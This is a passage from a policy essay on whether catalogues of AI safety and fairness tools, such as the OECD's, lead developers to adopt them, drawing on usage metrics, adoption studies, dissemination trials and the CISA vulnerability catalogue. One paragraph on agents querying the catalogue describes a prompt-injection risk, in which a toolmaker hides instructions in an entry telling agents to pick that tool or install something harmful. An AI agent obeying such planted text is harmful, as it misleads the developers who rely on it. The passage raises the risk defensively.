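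The volunteers were unpaid, and many took part because they wanted to learn about harms from AI. The researchers recruited some through the toolkits' own chat channels. The volunteers were probably keener than the average developer, which makes it more worrying that the toolkits did not broaden their thinking. The improvement in their use of fairness methods may owe as much to the tutorial as to the software, and a developer who finds the same toolkit in a catalogue gets no tutorial unless they look for one.

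People also used the same toolkit quite differently depending on their training, their personal backgrounds and especially their employers' incentives. The same factors influenced whether they noticed its limitations. Balayn (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, likewise found no common standard in developers' concerns about harm or their responses to it. If this is right, nobody can assign a catalogued tool a single expected benefit, because the benefit depends heavily on who uses it.

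### Where tools stop fitting

Researchers studied what teams needed from fairness tools well before catalogues listed hundreds of them. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267, because they thought tools would help industry only if the tools' designers understood its needs. Later studies suggest that many designers still didn't understand them.

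Sometimes the problem is incompatibility. In 2021, Lee and Singh compared six open-source fairness toolkits with what practitioners wanted. Thirunahari, in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, reports that the flaws they found included compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools and inadequate documentation. A team may have to convert its model or data into another format before it can run any tests, and often discovers this only after choosing the toolkit.

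A tool can also work as designed but measure the wrong thing. In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 34 papers on how people evaluate trustworthy AI and reported that practitioners struggle to turn a concern about fairness into a number that a toolkit can calculate. Balayn and colleagues cite interview studies, including one by Deng and colleagues, in which participants often inappropriately redefined their modelling task to fit the tools they had.

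A team might change its product to suit a tool, and perhaps make the product worse. Suppose a lender predicts how many days late each customer will pay, and its fairness toolkit handles only yes-or-no predictions. The team could retrain the model to predict "late" or "not late" so that the toolkit works, but the model would then treat a customer who pays one day late like one who pays a year late.

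General-purpose checklists have a similar weakness. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that designers make such resources broad to suit many kinds of system, but the resources can end up too general to use. Someone then has to adapt the checklist, which takes time a team may not have planned for.

Time is a barrier even when a tool needs no adapting. McCormack and Bendechache describe questionnaires as thorough but typically slow to complete. They also cite researchers who tried to reduce age bias in job selection with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The work took so much human effort that the researchers considered the toolkits impractical for real applications. Both toolkits are free, so a developer who compares tools by price would miss their main burden, which is the effort of using them.

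Companies can also struggle to fill in questionnaires about their systems because they often know little about the outside data those systems use. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model may be unable to answer basic questions about the model's training data, even if it wants to.

Catalogue keepers could warn developers about some of these obstacles, though they can't give an engineer the authority to delay a launch. The OECD's template has fields for programming languages, technology platforms and required skills, which help developers avoid incompatible tools when those fields are filled in. It doesn't appear to have fields for the data a tool needs or the time it takes to set up. An entry that began "needs each applicant's age and sex; allow two weeks" would save some teams from a bad choice, but it might put others off a tool they ought to use.

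Nearly all of this research concerns fairness toolkits, and much of it was done before most companies had chatbots. There seem to be few comparable studies of how teams choose guardrails or vulnerability scanners. Some of the barriers probably matter less for guardrails, which act automatically, without anyone having to interpret their output first. But a guardrail runs on every request, so a slow one delays every user. Scanners are more like fairness toolkits, because someone has to read the report, decide which failures matter and get them fixed.

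The studies are also much better at showing why people struggle with tools than when they give up on them. A two-hour interview can reveal that a toolkit is confusing, but not whether the team adopted it in the sense of still running it a year later.

### Counting users

Toolmakers and vendors often quote impressive usage figures. Mindgard's *41 Best AI Red Teaming Tools* (2026) claims that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue, use Promptfoo, an open-source tool for attacking AI models. Mindgard sells red-teaming software and cites the figure as proof of demand, so it has an interest in a large number. The claim may still be right, but it would be true even if one engineer at each company had run Promptfoo once, so it doesn't show how many teams test every release.

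Public records offer several other ways to count, and each of them measures something different:

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | GitHub accounts that bookmarked the project | Many users never star a tool, and some stars are fake |
| Downloads | Copies that people or machines fetched | Automated systems may fetch the same tool thousands of times |
| Dependent projects | Public projects that list the tool as a component | Private code is invisible, and so are tools that people run separately |
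| Calls in code | Places where public code is written to run the tool | The code may never run, or nobody may read the results |
| Survey answers | People who say they use the tool | Enthusiasts are more likely to reply |

Download counts are especially hard to interpret. If a team of five tests its software automatically 50 times a day, and each test downloads a fresh copy of a scanner, the team will generate 1,500 downloads in a month. A bank with 200 developers might instead download one copy and let everyone install it from an internal server, in which case the package registry would record a single download.

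Dependency counts are harder to inflate, but they favour some kinds of tool over others. An application can't run without its guardrail, so developers normally list the guardrail as a dependency. They can run a scanner like garak on a finished model from a separate computer, without mentioning it in the product's code. If 100 teams used each tool, the guardrail could easily look several times as popular.

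Searching code for calls to a tool gets closer to measuring actual use, and it can also show when projects drop the tool. A researcher could take a few thousand public AI projects on GitHub and use their histories to find when each first called a safety tool, whether the call was still there a year later and what replaced it. Comparing those dates with the dates on which the OECD listed each tool would give a first hint of whether listing makes any difference, but not firm evidence. The OECD automatically picks up tools that are already popular, and a tool that is gaining users quickly might have kept gaining them without being listed.

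Nobody seems to have published usage counts for the tools in the OECD's catalogue. Analyses of the catalogue so far, including the one by Papademas and colleagues, describe what toolmakers have supplied. A count of 938 tools gives almost no indication of how much they are used.

Even good usage data would not show whether teams had chosen well. McCormack and Bendechache describe an experiment with fairkit-learn, a free toolkit that helps engineers train fairer models. Its makers found that students using it balanced fairness and accuracy better than students using AI Fairness 360 or scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library. The result deserves some suspicion because the makers were testing their own product. But if it holds up, a catalogue that ranks tools by popularity could steer developers towards a weaker tool.

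### When an AI agent chooses the tool

All of these studies assume that a person picks the tool, which is becoming less true. In an essay in OpenUK's July 2026 report on AI openness, Hannah Foxwell, who co-founded the software security company BIMP, writes that many developers now manage a fleet of AI agents instead of writing code all day. She concludes that software tools must suit the agents as well as the people supervising them. This is one practitioner's opinion, but AI now writes a large share of new software, and an agent that writes a program usually also chooses the program's libraries.

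There seems to be little public evidence on which safety tools agents choose. Left to themselves, they probably prefer tools that appeared often in their training data. A guardrail from 2023 with hundreds of tutorials would then have a large advantage over a better one from last month. Agents that search the web before choosing would be less biased in this way, but they would also find vendors' lists of the "best" tools, such as Mindgard's list of 41, which includes Mindgard itself.

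Agents may also make developers less inclined to look for an existing tool. Foxwell argues that a product simple enough for an agent to build from a couple of prompts is unlikely to succeed as a subscription. Something similar could happen to free tools. A developer who wants to compare a model's approval rates across groups can have an agent write the check in a few minutes, which is quicker than searching a catalogue and reading documentation. Even if the check is correct, no outsider will have reviewed it, and the next team will write a slightly different one, bringing back the duplication that catalogues were supposed to reduce. Tools that depend on a large collection of known attacks or on carefully labelled test data are much less likely to be replaced in this way, because an agent can't easily produce either on request.

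A catalogue could reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which InfoQ (2025) describes as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and resources. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024. By the time it donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation, developers had built more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that make a tool or database available to agents. SD Times lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the coding tool Cursor among the products that support MCP.

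If the OECD ran such a server, a developer could ask a coding agent to protect a customer-support assistant from hidden instructions in documents. The agent would search the catalogue for prompt-injection guardrails that work with the team's programming language. It would get back a short list of tools with each one's licence, latest update and any test results, then install one of the tools and write the code to connect it to the assistant. The developer might never visit the OECD's website or know that the catalogue existed.

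TrustedMCP, the directory in the catalogue that grades MCP servers for security, already works roughly like this. It offers its grades to other programs through a free interface, according to its OECD listing. Its own MCP server also checks which connectors a user has installed. The OECD doesn't appear to offer a comparable interface to its catalogue, so an agent would have to read the web pages as a person does.

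Blank fields, such as the missing lifecycle stage on OpenGuardrails' entry, would matter more to an agent that filters strictly than to a person who reads the descriptions. If no entry gives error rates, an agent can't compare them and may instead rely on the number of GitHub stars, which the OECD displays.

The catalogue also poses a security risk to agents, because they read its descriptions as input and toolmakers supply many of them. Someone could hide an instruction in a description telling agents to choose that tool and ignore the others, or to install something harmful. OECD staff who review submissions for accuracy might not notice text written for a machine. A catalogue that serves agents would therefore need to screen its entries for prompt injection, perhaps with one of the guardrails it lists.

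A simpler way to influence agents is AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents that appeared in the second half of 2025. A team could use it to tell every agent working on a project to run garak before each release and not to add guardrails without asking. Someone still has to choose garak, and a catalogue might help them. Agents could then follow that instruction in hundreds of decisions that no human looks at, even long after a better scanner has come out.

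Letting agents query catalogues directly would give catalogue keepers some of the usage data they lack. Each query would show what someone was trying to protect and which tools the catalogue offered. If agents also reported which tool they installed and whether it worked, the OECD could collect far more evidence in a month than its use cases have provided so far. Companies would have to agree to share this data, and many would refuse for the same reasons they don't write use cases now.

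## Experiments on recommending tools and practices

When people hear about a good tool or method and nothing else in their work changes, a few try it and most carry on as before. Researchers have found roughly this in software, schools and medicine. None of the studies below tested a catalogue of AI tools, so they can only suggest what a listing achieves. A catalogue is a form of passive dissemination, which means making information available or sending it out with no further help, follow-up or obligation, and several of the studies tested other forms of it.

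### A recommendation nobody asked for

*Sorry to Bother You* (Brown and Parnin, 2019) describes a bot that recommended Error Prone, a free program that checks Java code for mistakes, to 52 open-source projects on GitHub that did not already use it. The bot sent each project a pull request that explained the tool, gave an example of a mistake it catches and added it to the project's build file, which controls how the software is put together. The maintainers only had to accept the change.

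Two of the 52 projects accepted, ten refused and 40 never replied. One of the two that accepted later removed Error Prone because it caused problems with the build. With so few projects, the true acceptance rate among similar ones could be from about 0.5% to 13%, which is low even at the top of that range.

Most of the objections were about the trouble that came with adding the tool. Eight comments mentioned broken builds, mainly because Error Prone had found mistakes in the project's code and stopped the build until someone fixed them. One maintainer wrote that, given the number of errors, it "would cause more harm than good". Five comments complained that the bot had messed up the formatting of the build file. Another maintainer was open to adding Error Prone, but wanted to see what it found in the project's own code instead of a generic example.

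The experiment had no comparison group, and Brown and Parnin deliberately made the bot crude, comparing it to a telemarketer who never leaves the script. Some of the 40 projects that didn't respond may have had no active maintainer. So 4% is a poor estimate of how often a good recommendation succeeds. A coding agent in 2026 could match the file's formatting and fix the reported errors before proposing the change, which might persuade some of the people who refused.

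Still, the bot did more than any catalogue does, because it brought the tool to the project and installed it. A developer who finds Error Prone in a catalogue has to install it themselves and then faces the same list of errors.

### Whose word developers trust

For *Peer Interaction Effectively, yet Infrequently, Enables Programmers to Discover New Tools*, Murphy-Hill and Murphy (2010) interviewed 18 programmers about how they had discovered their tools. The interviewer listed seven ways of discovering a tool and asked which two were most effective, meaning most likely to lead to using the tool again. Twelve people chose watching a colleague use it, and nine chose a colleague's recommendation. Only one chose a written description on a website or in a publication, the option most like a catalogue entry. Four others called written descriptions ineffective because they didn't trust them or suspected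 marketing.

One of their examples shows why colleagues are persuasive. A programmer had made many changes to shared code after running FindBugs, another code checker. A coworker asked why, saw the FindBugs report and installed the program. The coworker could see that it had found real problems in code they both worked on, which is what the maintainer had wanted from Brown and Parnin's bot.

Unfortunately, this doesn't happen often. When the programmers traced how they had found particular tools, only eight of the 36 discoveries came from colleagues. Ten came from exploring the menus of software they already had, and three from written descriptions. The sample was small and came mostly from an open-source conference. The interviewer always read the two options involving colleagues first, which may have raised those options' scores.

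A much larger study had similar results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers while the company introduced two AI coding agents. First use spread mainly through engineers' social networks. According to a blog post by Austin Z. Henley, a developer's odds of trying one of the agents were 54% higher if at least a quarter of the developer's code reviewers had recently used it. For someone with a 20% chance otherwise, that would mean about 28%. The reviewers' influence may not explain all of this difference, since people who review each other's code do similar work and may try a tool for the same reason.

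What gets people to try a tool may also differ from what keeps them using it. At Microsoft, engineers' continued use had more to do with how much they coded than with their demographics.

The main evidence that just telling developers about a tool can get them to use it comes from a newsletter at Google. Employees have posted the one-page *Testing on the Toilet* in the company's restrooms since 2006, and some issues introduce a tool. In *Do Developers Discover New Tools On The Toilet?*, Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2019) used company logs to count how many people ran each of 12 such tools per day. They used each tool's earlier trend and the use of more than 10,000 other tools to predict what would have happened without the newsletter, then compared the prediction with actual use over the next three weeks.

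The newsletter generally increased use, although the increase depended on how many developers needed the tool, how many already used it and how memorable its name was. Use of some tools rose and then subsided, and the researchers did not expect a newsletter to produce lasting adoption by itself. Google was also a favourable place to try this, because fellow employees wrote the recommendations and most developers used the same software, so a reader could probably run the new tool straight away. The researchers left out six newsletters because their tools never reached ten users a day, which may have removed some failures.

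A catalogue has none of these advantages unless someone the team trusts points to it. This may matter especially for security. Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues cite a survey by Witschey and colleagues, which found that being able to watch peers use a security tool was the best predictor of whether developers would use one.

### Attention without use

*Launch-Day Diffusion* (Kraishan, 2025) tracked 138 AI projects that appeared in 2024 and 2025 on Hacker News, a site where programmers post and vote on links. The projects gained an average of 121 GitHub stars within a day and 289 within a week. The typical project gained far fewer, because a few very popular ones raised the average.

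Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*, studied 1,814 AI projects posted on the site. Most were posted within a week of their creation and had few earlier figures for comparison, so the researchers ran their before-and-after test on 163 projects that were at least six months old. These gained significantly more stars, copies and new contributors in the month after the post than in the month before.

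Neither study compared these projects with similar ones that nobody had posted. People often post a project when it has news, such as a major release, and the release might have brought stars anyway. At least 19% of the posts came from people who had worked on the project and could choose when to post.

New contributors are a better sign of use than stars because they have at least worked on the code, but a project can attract them without any company running it in a product. The two studies therefore show that a busy website can get a tool noticed, but not how many of the people who noticed it were using it a month later.

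This kind of attention could affect which tools a catalogue lists, because the OECD chooses many of its technical tools partly by their stars. Kraishan found that projects posted at the best hours gained about 200 more stars than those posted at the worst hours, so a tool near the OECD's cut-off could get in because its maker posted it at a good time of day.

### Sending evidence to schools and doctors

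Researchers in education and medicine have tested passive dissemination on a much larger scale, with proper comparison groups. The largest experiment took place in English primary schools. Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues (2017), in *'Literacy Octopus' Dissemination Trial*, randomly divided 12,500 schools, more than 80% of all those in England, into five groups of 2,500. Four groups received research-based material on teaching literacy:

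- a printed guide to improving reading
- a magazine, a fortnightly email and access to a searchable database of teaching programmes
- a link to recorded talks and other material from a conference
- a free subscription to a website with step-by-step visual guides

The fifth group received nothing. In the next year's national English tests, pupils in each of the other four groups scored 0.01 standard deviations higher than pupils in the fifth, or about a seventh of a point on a scale from 160 to 240. This difference is too small to distinguish from zero, and the trial was large enough to rule out a gain of even half a point. The following year's pupils did no better.

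The second group's database is the closest thing to a catalogue in any of these experiments. Nobody monitored how schools used the material, so it is unclear from the result whether the database was useless or hardly anyone opened it.

The same team did monitor this in a smaller trial, *Evidence-based literacy support* (2017). They recruited 823 schools and assigned 60 to each of nine kinds of support, leaving 283 for comparison. Some schools received only material like that in the larger trial. Others also got invitations to events, training sessions or online seminars. Of the 540 schools offered support, 42% did not engage with it, and only 38% did at least as much as the organisers had planned.

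Pupils' results did not improve under any of the nine arrangements, even in schools that engaged more. Small gains are still possible, since the margin of error was around 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers also found no increase in teachers' use of research on any of six measures, but that result is weak because few schools answered the survey. For four of the measures, they had answers from only 195 of the 540 supported schools, compared with 191 of the 283 others.

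Of 120 participating teachers who answered questions about the effects, 80% thought that taking part had helped them change their classroom practice at least a little. They may well have been right, but the changes didn't show up in their pupils' test scores. The OECD's use cases could mislead in the same way.

The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that commissioned the trials, concluded in *The Literacy Octopus* that "light-touch interventions and resources alone are unlikely to make a difference". It has since moved towards giving schools more structured support.

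Doctors seem to respond slightly better than schools. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 84 studies in *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (2020). Most compared health professionals who received guidelines, articles or similar material with others who did not. In the randomised trials that measured whether professionals followed the recommendations, the material increased the share who did by a median of 4 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 1 and 9 points.

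The reviewers concluded that printed material probably makes little or no difference to patients' health. They considered half of the 32 randomised trials to be at risk of bias in how they assigned participants, and they could not tell which features made some material work better. Computerised versions may do no better than paper ones, though the evidence for that is thin. *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials on primary care physician knowledge, behaviour, and patient outcomes*, an earlier and less encouraging review, pooled comparable results from studies of family doctors and other primary care physicians and found no significant effect on their behaviour.

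### Do the results apply to developers?

The best reason to expect more from a tool catalogue is that a developer can try a free tool in minutes. A developer can install a vulnerability scanner and have the first results the same afternoon, whereas a teacher trying a new way of teaching reading has to plan lessons around it and may wait a year for the pupils to be tested.

The school trials also measured a final outcome, pupils' scores. The equivalent for a catalogue is whether AI systems become safer, which is a demanding test for a list. A catalogue could double the number of people who try a scanner without detectably changing safety, so a study that measured only safety would miss the increase.

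Another difference is that people who search a catalogue already want a tool. The schools in the larger trial had not asked for the material, and Brown and Parnin's bot interrupted maintainers who were busy with other things. Someone who searches the OECD's catalogue for a guardrail is surely more likely to install what they find. But many of these people would have found a guardrail anyway, through a search engine, a colleague or a coding agent, so the catalogue makes a difference only to those who would otherwise have ended up with a worse tool or none.

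However, trying a tool is only the easy part of using it. The maintainers who rejected Error Prone did not have to install anything, but they would have had to fix the errors it found. Developers who run a vulnerability scanner likewise have to fix the failures it finds.

The median gain across the medical trials was only 4 percentage points, even though a doctor can sometimes follow a recommendation by writing a different drug's name on a prescription, which takes no longer than installing software. This also casts doubt on the idea that people will act on a recommendation if it is easy to follow.

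A gain of that size could be worthwhile because a listing costs little. For illustration, if 5,000 teams read about a guardrail and 4% adopted it as a result, 200 more teams would be using it. Nobody knows how many teams read the OECD's entries.

On balance, a listing will probably lead some extra people to try a tool, mostly people who were already looking for one. I would be surprised—

and so, to judge by their conclusions, would the researchers who ran the school trials—if it did much for lasting use on its own.

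### Listing tools in random order

The people who run a catalogue could measure the effect of a listing directly, at little cost:

1. Staff review submissions as usual and accept the tools that qualify.
2. A computer randomly assigns each accepted tool to go online immediately or six months later.
3. Researchers record how much people use every tool at the start and again after six months, just before the second group goes online.
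4. They compare the growth of the two groups.

Because the tools are listed in random order, a difference between the groups is unlikely to arise just because better or faster-growing tools were listed earlier. Random order also makes download counts more useful than usual, because automated downloads inflate the counts in both groups, which adds noise to the comparison but doesn't favour either group.

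The number of tools needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect and how much growth varies between tools. It is convenient to measure growth as the natural logarithm of use at the end divided by use at the start, so that a tool going from 200 users to 300 counts the same as one going from 2,000 to 3,000. The usual formula for the number of tools in each group is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

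Here, s is the standard deviation of log growth and d is the logarithm of the effect to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists, known as 80% power.

Suppose s is 0.8. If listing raises use by 50%, d is the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.405, and the trial needs about 61 tools in each group. If listing raises use by 20%, d is about 0.182 and the trial needs about 302 in each group.

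The value of 0.8 for s is an assumption. If use of the typical tool grew by half, it would mean that about two-thirds of tools fell between losing a third of their users and more than tripling them. If s were 1.2, the trial would need about 137 or 680 tools per group. Researchers could reduce these numbers by adjusting for each tool's earlier growth, as far as it predicts later growth.

A small trial could also miss a real effect. If a trial with 61 tools in each group found no difference between the groups, listing could still be raising use by as much as a third.

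The OECD's main difficulty would be finding enough tools. It uploaded about twenty entries in a month in autumn 2026, and some were checklists or other documents with no downloads to count. If half were suitable software, the OECD would need about a year to find 122 tools and five years to find 604. The Trusted AI Commons might be faster, because it plans to open with a collection of existing work and could release a random half of it first. But a new website may have too few visitors for a listing to matter.

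Competition between tools could distort the result. If a listed guardrail took users from one still waiting to be listed, listing would look effective even though no additional team had a guardrail. Researchers could check for this by measuring total use of each kind of tool. They should also leave out tools that are already well known, since one more listing would hardly affect them.

Toolmakers might reasonably object to waiting six months. The OECD could explain the arrangement in its next call for submissions and exempt urgent tools, such as one that addresses a newly discovered attack.

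It could also start with tools it already lists. It could feature a random 302 of them over six months, about twelve a week, and compare their use with that of 302 others. This would test the effect of prominence instead of listing, but it would require no delays. The catalogue is large enough if about 600 of its entries are software whose use can be counted. Another count a year later would show whether the new users had stayed.

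## Built-in tools, obligations and hands-on help

Developers who pass over a tool in a catalogue may still use it if it runs automatically, a rule requires it or somebody helps them install it. Evidence from ordinary software supports automatic tools and, less clearly, binding rules. The evidence for hands-on help comes mostly from one company.

### Where the warning appears

Facebook tried two ways of giving developers the results of Infer, a tool that reads a program's code without running it and reports likely crashes and other errors. At first, Infer ran every night over all the code of Facebook's Android app, and the Infer team assigned the issues it found to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers acted on almost none of the 20 to 30 issues assigned this way. The team then had Infer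 comment on each code change while colleagues reviewed it. Developers fixed over 70% of these issues, although the analysis and its rate of false reports were the same.

The developers gave two reasons. An issue from the nightly list interrupted their other work, while a review comment arrived when they were already thinking about that code. Some issues on the list also went to people who had nothing to do with them, because it is hard to tell who should fix an old error.

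Timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. During code review, Infer reported only errors that the new change introduced, while the nightly run covered old code too. Old errors that nobody has noticed often do little harm. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports a similar difference: developers considered 74% of the issues shown during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code that Google had already accepted. Facebook's first attempt was also tiny. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is so large that timing surely accounts for some of it.

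Google's early attempts were less successful. In 2006 it put nightly results from the code checker FindBugs on a dashboard, which few engineers used. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. Google also showed the warnings during code review, as part of developers' normal workflow, but stopped in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers distrust the tool.

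Google succeeded with Error Prone, the same program that the recommendation bot offered to open-source projects with little success. Before enforcing a new check, the Error Prone team ran it over all of Google's code, prepared fixes for the errors it found and sent them to the responsible teams for approval. The Error Prone team then made the compiler, which turns source code into working software, reject new code with that error. The bot had left existing errors for maintainers to fix. At Google, only 2% of surveyed developers who received a fix responded negatively. Few organisations could copy Google's approach exactly, because Google keeps nearly all its code in one place and its developers share one build system.

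A team could put an AI scanner such as garak in the same position, so that it tests every change to a chatbot's instructions, but speed would be an obstacle. Infer finishes in about 15 minutes, while a scan that collected ten replies to each of 2,000 prompts, at two seconds per reply, would take about 11 hours. Running 20 requests at once would cut that to about half an hour. The team could run a short test on each change and the full scan overnight, but the overnight results would then arrive as a list. They would also be harder to act on, because Infer points to a line of code, while a 12% failure rate on some family of attacks doesn't show a developer what to change.

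### Automatic updates

When a component that a project uses needs updating, GitHub's Dependabot reports the problem and opens a pull request with the new version, so a developer only has to accept the change. Its "version updates" cover every new release, while its "security updates" appear only when the version in use has a published vulnerability.

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,823 projects and found that developers accepted about 70% of the ordinary updates and 75% of the security updates that a bot proposed. They merged half of the accepted ordinary updates within about four hours. These rates overstate acceptance in general, because the study included only projects that had already accepted at least ten of the bot's requests. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that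 developers accepted only about a third of an earlier bot's requests, although projects with such a bot updated their components 1.6 times as often as others.

Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, measured how long projects took to install security fixes for Java libraries once the fixes were available. They sorted 1,677 updates by whether the project showed signs of using Dependabot at the time:

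| Dependabot in the project | Share of updates | Median delay | Took over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of it | 59.2% | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 32.3% | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 8.5% | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

Teams that switch on version updates are probably more careful anyway, so the bot may not account for the whole 100-day difference. The table also leaves out projects that never installed the fix. The researchers saw an update in only 1,677 of the 44,450 cases where a project depended on a vulnerable library.

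Their most useful finding for catalogue keepers is that most projects seem to have received the fix through routine maintenance, without anyone acting on the published warning. In a sample of 171 updates with a pull request or a discussion attached, only 12 mentioned the vulnerability, although the US government had usually published it in a public database by then.

Automation can overload developers with alerts and requests. Dependabot opened over 75 million pull requests in 2022, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025), and it alerts every project that uses a vulnerable component, even if the flaw can't affect that project. He, He and colleagues surveyed 131 developers, and 31% agreed that the bot often opened more requests than they could handle. About 11% of the projects they studied had replaced it.

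Automatic updates can also deliver an attack, as the European Commission found with Trivy. Dependabot offers a "cooldown" setting that holds back new releases for a chosen time. Waiting a week would have kept out the malicious versions of Trivy, but delaying a genuine fix that long leaves a known vulnerability open.

### Defaults and approved lists

When a safety tool is on by default, a team doesn't have to choose one. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, screens what goes into and comes out of the OpenAI models it hosts unless a customer changes the settings. A start-up that builds on these models therefore has a guardrail even if nobody there knows what a guardrail is. There seems to be no public count of how many customers weaken the filter or turn it off, so it is hard to say how often the default stays in place.

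Google's experience suggests that a default check has to do more than warn. Its compiler team found that developers ignored warnings, so it made new checks produce errors that stopped the code from compiling. Guardrails differ in a similar way, since some only record harmful replies while others block them.

People will tolerate a tool that blocks their work only if it is nearly always right. Google required that compiler checks never reject correct code. It allowed up to 10% of a check's code review comments to be unhelpful, and switched off checks that exceeded that limit until their makers improved them. Many guardrails would meet neither standard on a service with few harmful requests, because most of their flags would be false alarms.

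A company can go further and let its developers install software only from its own registry. The security team decides what goes in, and the rule can apply to coding agents as well as people. The registry keeps out unapproved tools, but it doesn't require teams to use the approved ones. If it contains three guardrails, a team can't install a fourth but may choose not to install any. Slow approvals also tempt developers to copy code in by hand. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether such registries make AI systems safer.

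### A catalogue that agencies must act on

The best evidence on compulsory catalogues comes from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of software flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened in November 2021. A flaw qualifies if it has a standard identifying number, attackers are using it and a remedy exists. CISA's directive *BOD 22-01* required federal agencies to fix listed flaws by set deadlines, usually within two or three weeks, or within six months for many older flaws. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Other organisations can use the catalogue but don't have to.

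Using internet scans by the security company Bitsight, Edwards (2024) found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw listed in the catalogue and 621 days to fix an unlisted one.

Much of this difference is not due to the listing. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws were of critical severity, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones. Organisations fixed listed and unlisted flaws of medium severity at almost the same speed, but they fixed listed flaws 1.8 times as fast as unlisted ones when the severity was high and 2.6 times as fast when it was critical. Even these comparisons overstate the catalogue's effect, because attackers were already using the listed flaws, and a company might have heard about that from its supplier or the news.

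CISA's own figures show a much smaller effect, although the agency had an incentive to report a large one. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that listed flaws were fixed an average of nine days sooner than others, or 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. The two sets of figures probably cover different organisations, and CISA compared means while Edwards compared medians.

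A better test compares organisations that must follow the catalogue with those that don't have to, because both groups face the same urgent flaws. Edwards found that federal agencies fixed 63% more of these flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Agencies met the one-week deadline for critical flaws 53.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

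CISA's data show a similar pattern. The share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, which were under no obligation but had enrolled in CISA's scanning service. If the share had started at 50% in both groups, it would now be 14% at the agencies and about 35% in the other group.

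The directive may not fully explain the federal agencies' lead. They also have a dashboard that shows their open flaws, and probably more money than small towns do. But in Edwards's data, government bodies as a whole were slow to fix flaws, so being part of a government doesn't seem to explain the lead by itself. The obligation probably helped, but agencies still missed nearly half of the most urgent deadlines.

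A compulsory list can also grow too long. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in a Verizon study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws listed in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, while the typical organisation had more listed flaws to fix.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the directive. Agencies now rank flaws by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the catalogue lists the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. They can put off fixing the low-risk ones. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) observes that some known flaws in government systems therefore no longer have to be fixed by a set date. That is a loss, but probably a smaller one than having agencies spend their time on harmless flaws while dangerous ones go unfixed.

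A catalogue of AI tools could not simply copy this arrangement. Each entry in CISA's catalogue has a remedy, and outsiders can often check whether an organisation has applied it. An agency ordered to "use an evaluation tool" could comply by choosing the easiest one, running it once and not acting on the result. A closer equivalent would list known failures in AI products, such as an attack that makes a particular assistant reveal customers' data, with a fix and a deadline for each.

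### AI laws and procurement rules

No AI law, code of practice or procurement rule in force in 2026 seems to require developers to choose tools from a public catalogue. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close. It obliges makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't give them a list of such tools. The Act also lets a company that follows certain technical standards presume that it meets the matching requirements, once the EU has published the standards' references in its official journal.

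Other laws, such as New York City's law on hiring software and Korea's AI Basic Act, create demand for tools without naming any. Chile's template for buying AI systems did suggest one, LIME, but it did not refer buyers to a catalogue either.

American procurement rules now refer suppliers to CISA's catalogue of software flaws. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has given suppliers until 7 December 2026 to adopt rules that match the new directive. An AI company that sells a cloud service to the government will have to prioritise the listed flaws in its software, but it will not have to look at the OECD's tools.

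A procurement office could create such a link without new legislation by asking bidders for results from a listed test that suits the product, or for an explanation of why they used another. Companies that had never searched the catalogue would then learn about it when they had money at stake.

### Box-ticking and weak tools

Opponents of mandatory tools object that people will do the least the rule allows, and that the rule will keep weak tools in use after better ones appear. Both dangers are real. Even people who use fairness toolkits voluntarily can treat them as a formality, and a company that wants only a certificate will look for the cheapest tool that earns one. Bias software used far outside American hiring still includes the four-fifths rule from 1978. If Chile's template had required LIME instead of suggesting it, public bodies would have been stuck with that method's faults.

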